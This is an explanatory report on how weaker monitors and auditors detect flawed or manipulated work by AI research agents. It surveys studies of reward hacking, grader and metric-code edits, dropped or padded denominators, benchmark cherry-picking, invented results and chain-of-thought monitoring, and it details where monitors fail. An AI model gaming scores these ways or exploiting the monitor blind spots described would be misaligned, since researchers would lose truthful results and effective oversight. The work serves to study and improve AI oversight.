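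A monitor can recognize metric misuse only if it knows what the experiment was for. A model that predicts hospital demand may have a small average error and still fail on the few days when the hospital is full. Average error is a poor metric if the aim was to avoid running out of beds, but a reasonable one for planning the annual budget. The logs can also help, since they may show that the agent computed several metrics and reported only the most favourable.

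A monitor can spot some implausible statistics without knowing the field. On a test set of 40 examples, accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so a model cannot score 81%. A short program could check this more reliably than a language model. To spot other implausible statistics, the monitor has to know something about the data. If 20% of the test labels were flipped at random, even a classifier that has learned the true rule will score only 80%, so a reported accuracy of 100% means that something is wrong.

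Early research agents made fairly crude numerical errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Sakana's original AI Scientist in which five of twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. A monitor that compares a paper's text with the logs should catch many such errors.

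### Two research agents on an invented task

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) looked for design, data and reporting faults in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In 2025, a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, accepted a paper that The AI Scientist v2 generated.

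The models behind these agents may have seen well-known benchmarks during training. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task, symbolic pattern reasoning, which they believed had no counterpart on the internet. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place, an even number of squares and a triangle before the first circle. The agents had to propose a method for the task, run experiments and write a paper.

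**Benchmark choice.** The agents could choose four of 20 benchmarks. These had random names and were shown with the best accuracy so far, which was higher on the easier ones. In the first version of their study (September 2025), Luo and colleagues report that Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. A random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs. The list was in random order, so this habit did not favour easy benchmarks, but it was also unrelated to the research question. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks when it could see the earlier results. It then made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not see them.

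**Data leakage.** Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory on data in which they had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so honest test accuracy could not go much above 80% or 70%. They found no clear sign that either system had looked at the test data, but both sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated their own, without disclosing this in the papers they wrote. In the September version of the study, The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. Agent Laboratory generated its own data set in one run, apparently to save time, and reported 66% where the limit was 70%. A monitor that knew about the flipped labels could have rejected the 100% scores at once, but it would have had no reason to suspect the 66% score.

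**Metric misuse.** The task had two equally valid metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each sequence a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

shape-weighted accuracy = (total weight of correctly classified sequences) / (total weight of all sequences).

If a model misclassifies a sequence with four shapes and correctly classifies one with a single shape, its ordinary accuracy is 50% and its shape-weighted accuracy is 1/5, or 20%. Colour-weighted accuracy works the same way with colours. Luo and colleagues could lower either weighted score by flipping labels on sequences with many shapes or many colours, then see whether the agents reported only the better one.

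The order of the metrics in the instructions affected what the systems reported more than the scores did. In the September version, Agent Laboratory reported only shape-weighted accuracy in all 20 runs in which that metric came first, including the ten in which it was less flattering. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 left out both metrics in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that either system was gaming the metrics.

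**Selection on test results.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each used a language model to score candidate experiments and pick one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates, ranked by their training and validation results, and reversed the order of their test scores. This would not have changed the choices of a system that ignored test scores. Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the top-ranked candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 switched to the bottom-ranked candidate nearly half the time.

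The developers of both systems gave the scoring step test results as an input, so selection on test results was part of the design and the agent did not have to decide to cheat. A monitor looking for a suspicious remark or command would find none. The reversed scores are artificial, though. In real projects, validation and test results mostly agree, so the usual effect is probably modest inflation, as in the best-of-20 example, rather than the promotion of a bad candidate.

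### What the auditor could detect

Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit finished projects, about half of which contained a given flaw. The auditor received the task description, the paper and rules for detecting that flaw, and answered yes or no with reasons. In a second condition, it also received the logs and code.

The current figures come from the article *PNAS* published on 5 October 2026. The auditor's accuracy was 53.7% from the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% with the logs and code. Its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.81. Liu and colleagues quote the same accuracy figures. In the September 2025 version, which covered four flaws, the accuracies were 51.4% and 74.0%. The published test added a fifth flaw, which Luo and colleagues call dataset fabrication (replacing or altering the intended data without clearly disclosing it).

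In the September version, the auditor was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. The main text of the *PNAS* article does not name the auditor, so part of the improvement may come from a change of model. The September version also reports results for each flaw separately, from 100 flawed and 100 clean projects.

| Flaw | Detection rate, paper alone | False-alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
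|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor flagged clean projects for leakage slightly more often than leaky ones. It did a little better on benchmark choice, possibly because the task description listed all the available benchmarks, so the auditor could see which ones the agent had not used. A monitor reading an ordinary report would not have that list.

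The logs and code helped most with data leakage, but this was a favourable test. The agents had not leaked test data on their own, so the researchers altered the code to put the test set inside the training set and changed the logs to match. An auditor that catches this may still miss subtler leakage, such as two scans of one patient split between the training and test sets. The researchers also planted the cases of metric misuse, whereas the poor benchmark choices and the selection on test results arose naturally. With logs and code, accuracy averaged about 77% on the two planted flaws and 71% on the two natural ones. The difference is small, and four flaws are too few to show what caused it, but it fits the concern that planted errors are easier to find.

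The auditor had both its highest detection rate and its highest false-alarm rate on benchmark choice, so it was partly just quicker to object there. Whether a benchmark is too easy is a matter of judgement, and more records do not settle it. The low detection rate for selection on test results may be due to an apparent copying mistake. The instructions printed in the September version for that flaw end by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received them in that form, some of its misses may have been correct answers about data leakage.

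False alarms add up when a developer checks every project for every flaw. At the September rates with logs and code, if the verdicts were independent, a clean project would pass all four checks only 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 = 23% of the time, and the other 77% of clean projects would get at least one false flag. Verdicts from the same model on the same project are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true share of clean projects falsely flagged could be lower, but following up the flags would still be a heavy burden.

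The *PNAS* results appear better in this respect. If the F1 score pools all the verdicts, the overall accuracy and F1 imply that the auditor, when given logs and code, has a detection rate of about 79% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%. The detection rate is close to September's, and the false-alarm rate is about half of September's. Even so, if 100 of 1,000 projects had a given flaw, the auditor would correctly flag about 79 and wrongly flag about 144, so nearly two out of three flags would be wrong.

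Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code for AI-generated research. They do not present their auditor as general-purpose. It was told in advance which flaw to look for, and it may miss unfamiliar flaws, deliberate deception and anything that leaves no trace in the logs. Its five target flaws did not include under-tuned baselines, and in the main experiments the researchers supplied the comparison scores, so the agents had little chance to weaken a baseline.

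### Weaker and stronger auditors

The September study used a single auditor, so it cannot show how detection changes with the capability gap. The gap itself is also unclear, because nobody measured whether Gemini 2.5 Flash was better or worse at these research tasks than o3-mini, the small early-2025 OpenAI model that The AI Scientist v2 used to write its code. The results are best read as a measure of how well a cheap 2025 model could audit research agents from about the same period.

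Newer and stronger models can sometimes find subtler faults when they have the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist credited Gemini 3.0 with uncovering a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found by reading the manuscript. In another case, Gemini 3.0 found that the code might not detect a feature of the data in the way the paper described. These are comments on individual reviews, not detection rates, but the papers were real and contained no flaws planted for an experiment.

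Language models do less well without the code. Luo and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark on which models struggled to identify errors in academic manuscripts. Even when models notice a problem, their scores may not reflect it. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which some AI reviewers raised integrity concerns about wholly fabricated papers but still scored them high enough for acceptance. A developer who looks only at a monitor's score could miss a warning in its written reasoning.

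The problem is hard even with full access. On a 2026 benchmark for auditing machine-learning research, made by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, the best AUROC was 0.77.

The gap between weaker and stronger monitors will probably be smallest for flaws that a monitor can catch by following a rule to compare two records, such as the runs an agent launched and the runs it reported. The gap will probably be largest for flaws that require the monitor to know something the rule doesn't supply, such as what a properly tuned baseline should score or which patients appear twice.

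## Changes to metric code and graders

A weak baseline or a leaky data split can mislead a reader even when the scoring code is correct. Many research agents can also edit the scoring code, including the grader, the program that decides whether each answer is right. Edited code that computes the wrong quantity may run without an error message because it is still a valid program.

### Eighty missing answers

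Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions. It answers 700 correctly and 220 incorrectly, and the other 80 time out. The reported accuracy depends on how the scoring code treats the time-outs.

| What the code does with the 80 time-outs | Calculation | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as wrong | 700 / 1,000 | 70.0% |
| Leaves them out | 700 / 920 | 76.1% |
| Counts them as correct | 780 / 1,000 | 78.0% |

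Leaving out the time-outs raises the score by 6.1 percentage points with no additional correct answers. In general, if a share p of all items is correct and the code drops a share d, none of them correct, the reported accuracy is p / (1 − d). Here that is 0.70 / 0.92 = 0.761. The change can also reverse a comparison. A baseline that answers 720 of the 1,000 questions correctly, with no time-outs, scores 72.0% and appears 4.1 points worse than the new model, although it got 20 more questions right.

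An agent can do this by accident. In pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis, the function for averages skips missing values by default. If an agent stores each time-out as a missing value and then computes the average, it gets 76.1%, with nothing in that line of code to show that time-outs were excluded.

Evaluation software offers similar choices. In Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a failed item stays in the denominator if the scorer gives it a verdict. If the scorer marks the item as unscored, Inspect leaves it out of the metrics but keeps a count of such items. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer can also return nothing, which leaves no score and adds nothing to that count. A monitor that checked only the number of unscored items would miss these cases. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* also describes an option to score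 items even if they ended in an error. An agent could therefore change a result through a setting, without editing the scoring code.

### When leaving items out is legitimate

Developers sometimes have good reasons to exclude items. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real programming problems. When OpenAI published results for its GPT-4.1 model, it left out 23 problems whose solutions could not run on its systems. It reported a score of 54.6% and said that counting the 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

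Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 problems, typically because a test needs internet access or the required software versions conflict. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other problem and none of the 16. The actual effect is probably far smaller, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 in other runs. Such exclusions are common, so published scores are often based on different numbers of problems. For example, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

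The code for a legitimate cleanup can be identical to code that hides 80 failures, so a monitor has to determine why the items failed. If a server outage interrupted the 80 attempts, they provide little information about the model, and the agent should ideally run them again. If the model was too slow, the time-outs are part of the result and belong in the denominator. The logs may help distinguish the two cases, because an outage would probably affect a block of consecutive questions, while a slow model would be more likely to time out on long questions throughout the test.

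The monitor also needs evidence of when the agent decided on the exclusions and whether it treated every model alike. A list of unusable questions drawn up before anyone has seen a score is much less suspicious than a rule the agent adds after seeing the 70.0% score. Even a neutral-sounding rule such as "ignore time-outs" favours the slower model, because it removes a different set of failures for each model. Scoring both models on the same 920 questions would be fairer, though it would still ignore the new model's slowness.

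Finally, the monitor needs the researcher's definition of the metric. If the instructions count unanswered questions as wrong, reporting 76.1% misstates the result, whatever caused the time-outs. If the instructions don't cover time-outs, the agent can avoid misleading readers by reporting both figures and explaining the difference, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1.

An edit to a grader can also be a repair. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems, are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mentioned. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Loosening a test inflates the score unless the test was unreasonable, in which case it makes the score more accurate. The monitor has to compare the edit with the task to tell which has happened.

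A mismatch between the reported metric and one recomputed with trusted code doesn't by itself prove manipulation. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave small language models three machine-learning tasks in which the agent could edit the evaluation script, then compared the two metrics. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the metrics differed in 11 of 240 cases. They therefore treated a mismatch as inconclusive unless the records also contained evidence of tampering or leakage.

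When the same models were free to make changes and were told to improve the metric, they tried to alter the evaluation or its reported result in half of the runs. That count includes any edit to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose, so it isn't a rate of deliberate cheating. The larger of the two models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a current research agent might behave quite differently.

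### Telling manipulation from honest failure

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested monitors on a version of the denominator problem. An agent had to match customer orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, but it could remove orders from the list. In one six-order example, an honest agent processed all six and got three wrong. Another agent processed three correctly and removed the other three. Both scored 100%, although each got only half of the orders right. The second agent's report was literally true, because every order still on its list was complete.

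Kezendirane restored the missing orders and recalculated the score to identify manipulation. The honest agent's score stayed at 100%, while the other agent's fell to 50%. The same repair would bring the 76.1% in the earlier example back to 70.0%.

The main test used 60 runs by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In 14, the agent removed unfinished orders or marked orders complete without doing the necessary work, and in another 35 it failed honestly. Kezendirane also measured how well the monitors could do the task themselves, which few studies do. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 9 of 10 tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 2.

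| Monitor | Definition of manipulation in the instructions | Manipulated runs flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two specific actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Any action that raises the score without real progress | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two specific actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Any action that raises the score without real progress | 9 | 1 |

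Changing the instructions mostly changed how readily Llama objected. Gemini separated the two groups better, with an AUROC of 0.80 against Llama's 0.64 under the broader definition. (These AUROCs exclude honest failures whose visible score was not inflated.) There were only 14 manipulated runs, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.66 to 0.93 for Gemini and 0.53 to 0.77 for Llama). The two models also differ in ways other than their ability at the task. The agent was the same throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of a better monitor, not a better agent.

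An agent can also inflate a score by adding easy items to the denominator. If it has completed two of four required orders, its score is 50%. Adding and completing two irrelevant orders raises this to 4/6, or 67%. Kezendirane scripted 25 such runs without mentioning the trick in the monitors' instructions. Gemini flagged none of them as manipulation, even under the broader definition, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders.

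When Llama had the full log, it flagged all 25 padded runs and none of 25 similar honest failures, but its explanations incorrectly described the agent as having removed required orders. A weak monitor's alarm can be useful even when its explanation is false, but a person who checked only the explanation might dismiss a correct alarm. When Kezendirane added a summary of each change to the log, Llama also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

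### Which changes inexpensive monitors recognize

The RH-Detect tests by Quan and colleagues covered a much wider range of behaviour. The table gives accuracy on the 5,021 test items at a threshold of 50. The four stronger monitors are Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, is missing from the table because it did not complete the tests.

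| Kind of hack | Example | Items (at most) | Four stronger monitors | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Replacing a checking function with one that always passes | 334 | 98.2–99.7% | 57.8% |
| Output style gaming | Filling a letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words | 2,261 | 90.8–95.3% | 66.2% |
| Evaluation gaming | Storing the expected answers instead of computing them | 1,976 | 78.8–91.7% | 85.6% |
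| Deception | Reading the answer to a word game from a file, then inventing plausible guesses | 407 | 89.8–92.1% | 90.4% |
| Environment exploitation | Extending a time limit instead of fixing slow code | 43 | 53.7–72.1% | 79.1% |

The near-perfect results on reward tampering cover a narrow kind of edit. All 334 items come from *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can rewrite both the file for its solution and the file that checks it. Quan and colleagues labelled an output as a hack if the rewritten checking file no longer contained one particular expression, which verifies that the solution uses the right numbers. A text search for that expression would reproduce every label.

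Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made one mistake on these items, and Llama 4 Scout made six. So cheap monitors can recognize when someone has removed an obvious check from a short file, but this is weak evidence that they would notice a single line that drops time-outs from a long scoring script.

Under the RH-Detect scheme, the denominator trick would probably count as evaluation gaming, which includes metric manipulation and changes to tests. All four stronger monitors were less accurate on evaluation gaming than on reward tampering, and Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was more than 19 points lower. But most of the evaluation gaming in the data isn't a change to metric code, so these figures don't measure how often the monitors would catch such a change.

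GPT-5 Nano got 141 of the 334 tampering items wrong, and many of these errors may have happened because it tends to raise false alarms. It still did better than Llama 4 Scout on evaluation gaming.

With only 43 environment items, the 95% interval around the measured accuracy of 72.1% runs from about 57% to 83%. These items also come only from MALT and TRACE, so the monitors may have struggled with the long records of tool use rather than with this kind of hack.

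### The drop on long records of tool use

The four stronger monitors lost 10.7 to 15.9 points of accuracy on MALT and TRACE, mainly because they missed more hacks. Their false-alarm rates, which can be calculated from the published averages, changed much less than their detection rates. Qwen 3.5 Flash's false-alarm rate rose by between 7 and 8 points, and the other three monitors' rates fell by 1 to 4 points.

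GPT-5 Nano's detection rate also fell, by 15.3 points, even though its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 83.0%. Its accuracy improved only because it raised far fewer false alarms on the long records.

Quan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the data sets differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The outputs even come from different agents, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o in School of Reward Hacks and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.5 in TRACE. A larger capability gap could have contributed to the drop, but so could the other differences.

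The drop also seems to be mostly due to TRACE. All 407 deception items come from MALT and make up nearly all of its 419 items, so accuracy on each data set can be estimated separately. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were each about 90% accurate on MALT but only 71% to 77% on TRACE.

The MALT estimate may be too favourable because it leaves out the longest records, which may be most like a real research project. Quan and colleagues excluded 153 outputs for length, all of them from MALT, and these included about a third of MALT's hacks.

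### Subtle hacks in TRACE

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a dataset for testing monitors on less obvious cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 517 trajectories, including the user's messages and the tool outputs. The researchers told it to make the hacks develop gradually during ordinary work, as if the agent didn't realize it was doing anything wrong. Of the trajectories, 268 contain a hack and 249 are clean, and the clean ones were meant to take some thought to recognize as clean.

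The hacks fall into 54 types, including deleting a failing test, weakening a check until it always passes and suppressing an error so that a failure looks like a success. In one trajectory, the agent sets a model's predictions on a held-out test set equal to the correct answers. Most tasks involve general software, and about 12% involve machine learning or AI.

Three software engineers reviewed the trajectories for realism and for the presence of a hack, and about 81% of the trajectories passed. Each judgement typically took between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour. Because the trajectories are simulations, they may lack the contradictions between files, logs and reports that a real experiment would leave.

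The "Detection Rate" that Deshpande and colleagues report is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for clean trajectories, not the share of hacks that a model caught. On TRACE, a monitor that never flagged anything would score about 33%, because its F1 would be 0% for hacks and 65% for clean trajectories. Random guessing would score about 50%.

On single trajectories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 45%. Kimi K2 Thinking, a freely downloadable model, scored 37%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower. GPT-5.2 reached 63% when it could compare several trajectories at once.

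Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed nearly all the hacks. If the score follows the stated definition, a result below 37% with no false alarms means the model caught fewer than one hack in 20. The same model had written the trajectories and led the other models on coding benchmarks. A model that codes well can evidently be a poor monitor, at least if it very rarely labels anything a hack.

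The instructions may explain part of this reluctance. The cheaper monitors in RH-Detect judged the same 517 trajectories, and three of those monitors were right more than 70% of the time by the estimates above. Quan and colleagues asked for the probability that the user would want the behaviour flagged. The instructions that Deshpande and colleagues published instead ask the monitor to compare several trajectories and find the outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one. If they used the same wording for single trajectories, the low scores may partly reflect a confusing question.

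Deshpande and colleagues report a "Match Rate" for different kinds of hack, which measures how often a model that detected a hack also described it correctly. Match rates were about 60% to 95% for mechanical exploits, such as editing tests or recognizing specific test inputs. They were 0% to 40% for hacks that require understanding the task's purpose, such as extracting hints from the problem description or misusing tools. These figures are averages over single and grouped trajectories, not detection rates.

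A monitor can spot the mechanical part of the denominator trick by noticing that the number of scored items has fallen from 1,000 to 920. But to judge whether excluding the other 80 is legitimate, it has to understand what the score was supposed to measure.

Neither RH-Detect nor TRACE varies the agent's strength in a controlled way. TRACE has only one agent, and in RH-Detect the agent changes along with the task.

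### How monitors explain hacks away

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen trajectories for each model to find out why it had succeeded or failed. In some of the misses, the user in the trajectory had accepted the work without noticing the hack, and the monitor treated this as permission, with remarks such as "the user explicitly accepted this". Researchers could easily give the same false reassurance. Someone who replies "76.1% looks good, write it up" may have approved the number without knowing about the missing time-outs.

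Monitors also tended to trust an agent that was open about a flaw, such as inefficient code. Openness is relevant when the agent tells the person who will use the result, but that person may never see a comment in the code or a remark halfway through the trajectory. A monitor would have to check whether the final report explains the flaw.

In other misses, the monitor saw the problem but classified it as poor engineering rather than reward hacking. More direct instructions did not solve this. Gemini made a similar mistake in Kezendirane's experiment when it described the irrelevant orders correctly but then treated the run as unfinished work. A monitor that looks for cheating may dismiss a flaw that seems accidental, even though accidentally excluding 80 time-outs inflates the score as much as doing so deliberately.

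When the models succeeded, they usually quoted the suspicious code and worked out its consequences, for example that a test comparing two identical values would always pass. They also compared the agent's action with what a legitimate solution would do. These patterns in successful answers don't prove that telling a monitor to follow the same steps would improve detection. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recompute the score without the questionable action, but has not tested this.

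## What the monitor is given to read

The flaws described so far leave traces in different records, so what a monitor can detect depends on which records it reads. Even a very capable monitor cannot recover a fact that is missing from all of the records it reads.

### Four records of an experiment

A monitor may read the agent's final report and results, its tool calls and their outputs, its written reasoning, or evidence from the machine that ran the work. Machine evidence includes job logs, file changes, network connections and the exact files given to the grading program. The agent writes its own report and reasoning, but separate software records the machine evidence, and the agent cannot edit that software if the developer has protected it properly.

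| Manipulation | Final outcome | Actions | Written reasoning | Machine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving 80 time-outs out of an average | The number of scored items, if the report gives it | The code that computes the average | A reason for the exclusion, if the agent noticed it | 1,000 attempts but 920 scores |
| Reporting the best of 20 runs | Usually nothing | The script that starts the runs and picks one | Possibly a remark about which run to report | 20 completed jobs |
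| Copying test answers from the internet | Perhaps a suspiciously high score | The download command | Possibly a remark about finding the answers | A network connection and a new file |
| Inventing results | Perhaps an impossible number | The code that writes the numbers | Possibly a remark about saving time | No job that could have produced them |

These traces usually appear, but not always. An agent can start a long script with one command, and the transcript then contains only what the script prints. None of the four records is likely to list the benchmarks that the agent passed over.

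### Judging by the outcome alone

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheating in agent benchmarks, describes a task in which agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that did this from the supplied data. Another found the hidden answers in a public code repository and converted them to the required format. Both submitted valid files and received the same score, so a monitor that saw only the files could not have told which agent had cheated.

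A monitor in this position may still appear to detect faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed this with a simulated customer-support desk, where a script handled refund requests correctly. Each faulty run was a correct run with one fault added, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, divided equally among six kinds of fault. Four of the six kinds left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

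Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, reading only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs of each of those four kinds. It had not detected any of the faults, because it would have read the same text if the run had been correct. Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged).

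The result was zero for all four kinds. The apparent detection rates depended on the type of request in which the faults occurred. For instance, the monitor objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but to none of 50 correctly handled requests of three other types, so faults that could occur only in refunds seemed easier to catch.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of the faulty runs whose replies had not changed and none of the 100 correct runs. (With only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.)

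Part of this improvement came from the instructions. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that the agent issued without the check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the refund policy.

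Even when it could see every step, the monitor rarely checked the reply itself. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise or claim to the reply, such as a statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The step-checking monitor caught nine, eight of which had the same wording. A research monitor could similarly confirm that every command ran properly but miss that the conclusion goes beyond the results.

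A fuller record also did not help Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Mohammadi tested it with only one set of instructions, so a lack of ability may not be the cause of the excessive flagging.

The results were less clear when Qwen2.5-14B handled the requests instead of the script. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs. The step-checking monitor flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47, while the monitor that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which affects the reply, so the reply contained some evidence of the fault. The checker could not recognize two of the six kinds of fault, and the agent and monitor were the same model.

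None of this was research work. But Luo and colleagues' auditor also performed close to chance when it had only the paper, and much better when it had the logs and code.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor may struggle to infer an agent's purpose from its code, but the agent sometimes states that purpose openly in its reasoning. The idea that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one this way largely goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues that OpenAI published in March 2025. In it, GPT-4o read the chain of thought of the more capable o3-mini. Mohammadi cites the study as evidence that monitors can do far better with the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone.

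*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also draws on the study, noting that models exploiting a flaw in a test often write remarks such as "Let's hack". A weak monitor can understand such a remark even if it could not have found the flaw in the code.

Korbak and colleagues argue that models have to write down some of their reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, but later training could change that.

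Many experimental manipulations require little reasoning. An agent can drop 80 time-outs or choose the best of 20 runs with one line of code. It may mention the decision in its reasoning out of habit, but it doesn't have to. If it drops the time-outs by accident, its reasoning will contain no warning. The argument that an agent must write out its reasoning applies better to an elaborate deception, such as keeping several files consistent with a false result.

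OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a broader test, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed one thing in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and the monitor had to tell whether this had affected the agent's behaviour. In others, the monitor had to identify the method the agent had used to solve a problem, or predict whether its output had a property such as reward hacking. OpenAI scored monitors with a measure called g-mean². In its basic form, this is

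g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that they did better still with access to everything the agent had written and done. One exception was a test of whether agents reveal that they are trying to please the user, where the reasoning contained little evidence of this.

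OpenAI also had several models monitor the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, so weak monitors were still at a disadvantage even when they could read the agent's reasoning. Monitors that could reason improved when given more time to do so. When the agent was o4-mini, they improved faster with extra reasoning if they could read its chain of thought. A developer with a weak monitor may therefore gain more from extra compute if the agent's reasoning is available.

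Agents were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller agent that reasoned for longer could roughly match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller agent was easier to monitor but needed more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

A developer can also get more reasoning from an agent after it finishes its work. OpenAI asked agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning the agents wrote before answering. This generally improved detection, especially for agents that had reasoned little the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the answers. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

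In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data sets from these evaluations on OpenAI's alignment blog. They also say OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring to detect reward hacking.

### When reasoning makes a monitor worse

Seeing the agent's reasoning doesn't help every monitor. Quan and colleagues gave monitors the same RH-Detect transcripts in full, without the agent's reasoning, and with only the reasoning. The table gives the AUROC for each version. Qwen3.5-4B judged 4,988 outputs, and the other two monitors judged 800.

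| What the monitor read | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5 Nano | Qwen 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.977 |
| Transcript without reasoning | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.950 |
| Reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

Removing the reasoning from the full transcript cut the share of pairs that Qwen3.5-4B ranked in the wrong order from about 22% to about 15%. The same change raised the share for Qwen 3.5 Flash from 2.3% to 5.0%.

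The experiment doesn't show why the small model improved. The reasoning makes a transcript longer, so Qwen3.5-4B may have missed important actions when it was included. It may also have accepted the agent's justifications, as larger monitors sometimes did on TRACE. Removing the reasoning doesn't help every weak monitor, since GPT-5 Nano scored the same either way.

All three monitors did poorly with the reasoning alone, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's results. The data may explain the difference. Some of the RH-Detect outputs come from models such as GPT-4o that don't normally write a separate chain of thought, so the reasoning-only version may often have contained little or nothing, while OpenAI tested agents trained to reason at length before answering. RH-Detect is therefore a weak test of how much a monitor can learn from a research agent's reasoning, but it shows that a developer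 should test a monitor with and without the reasoning before choosing what to give it.

### Legibility and coverage

Reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the monitor can understand it and the important steps are there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls these properties legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4.

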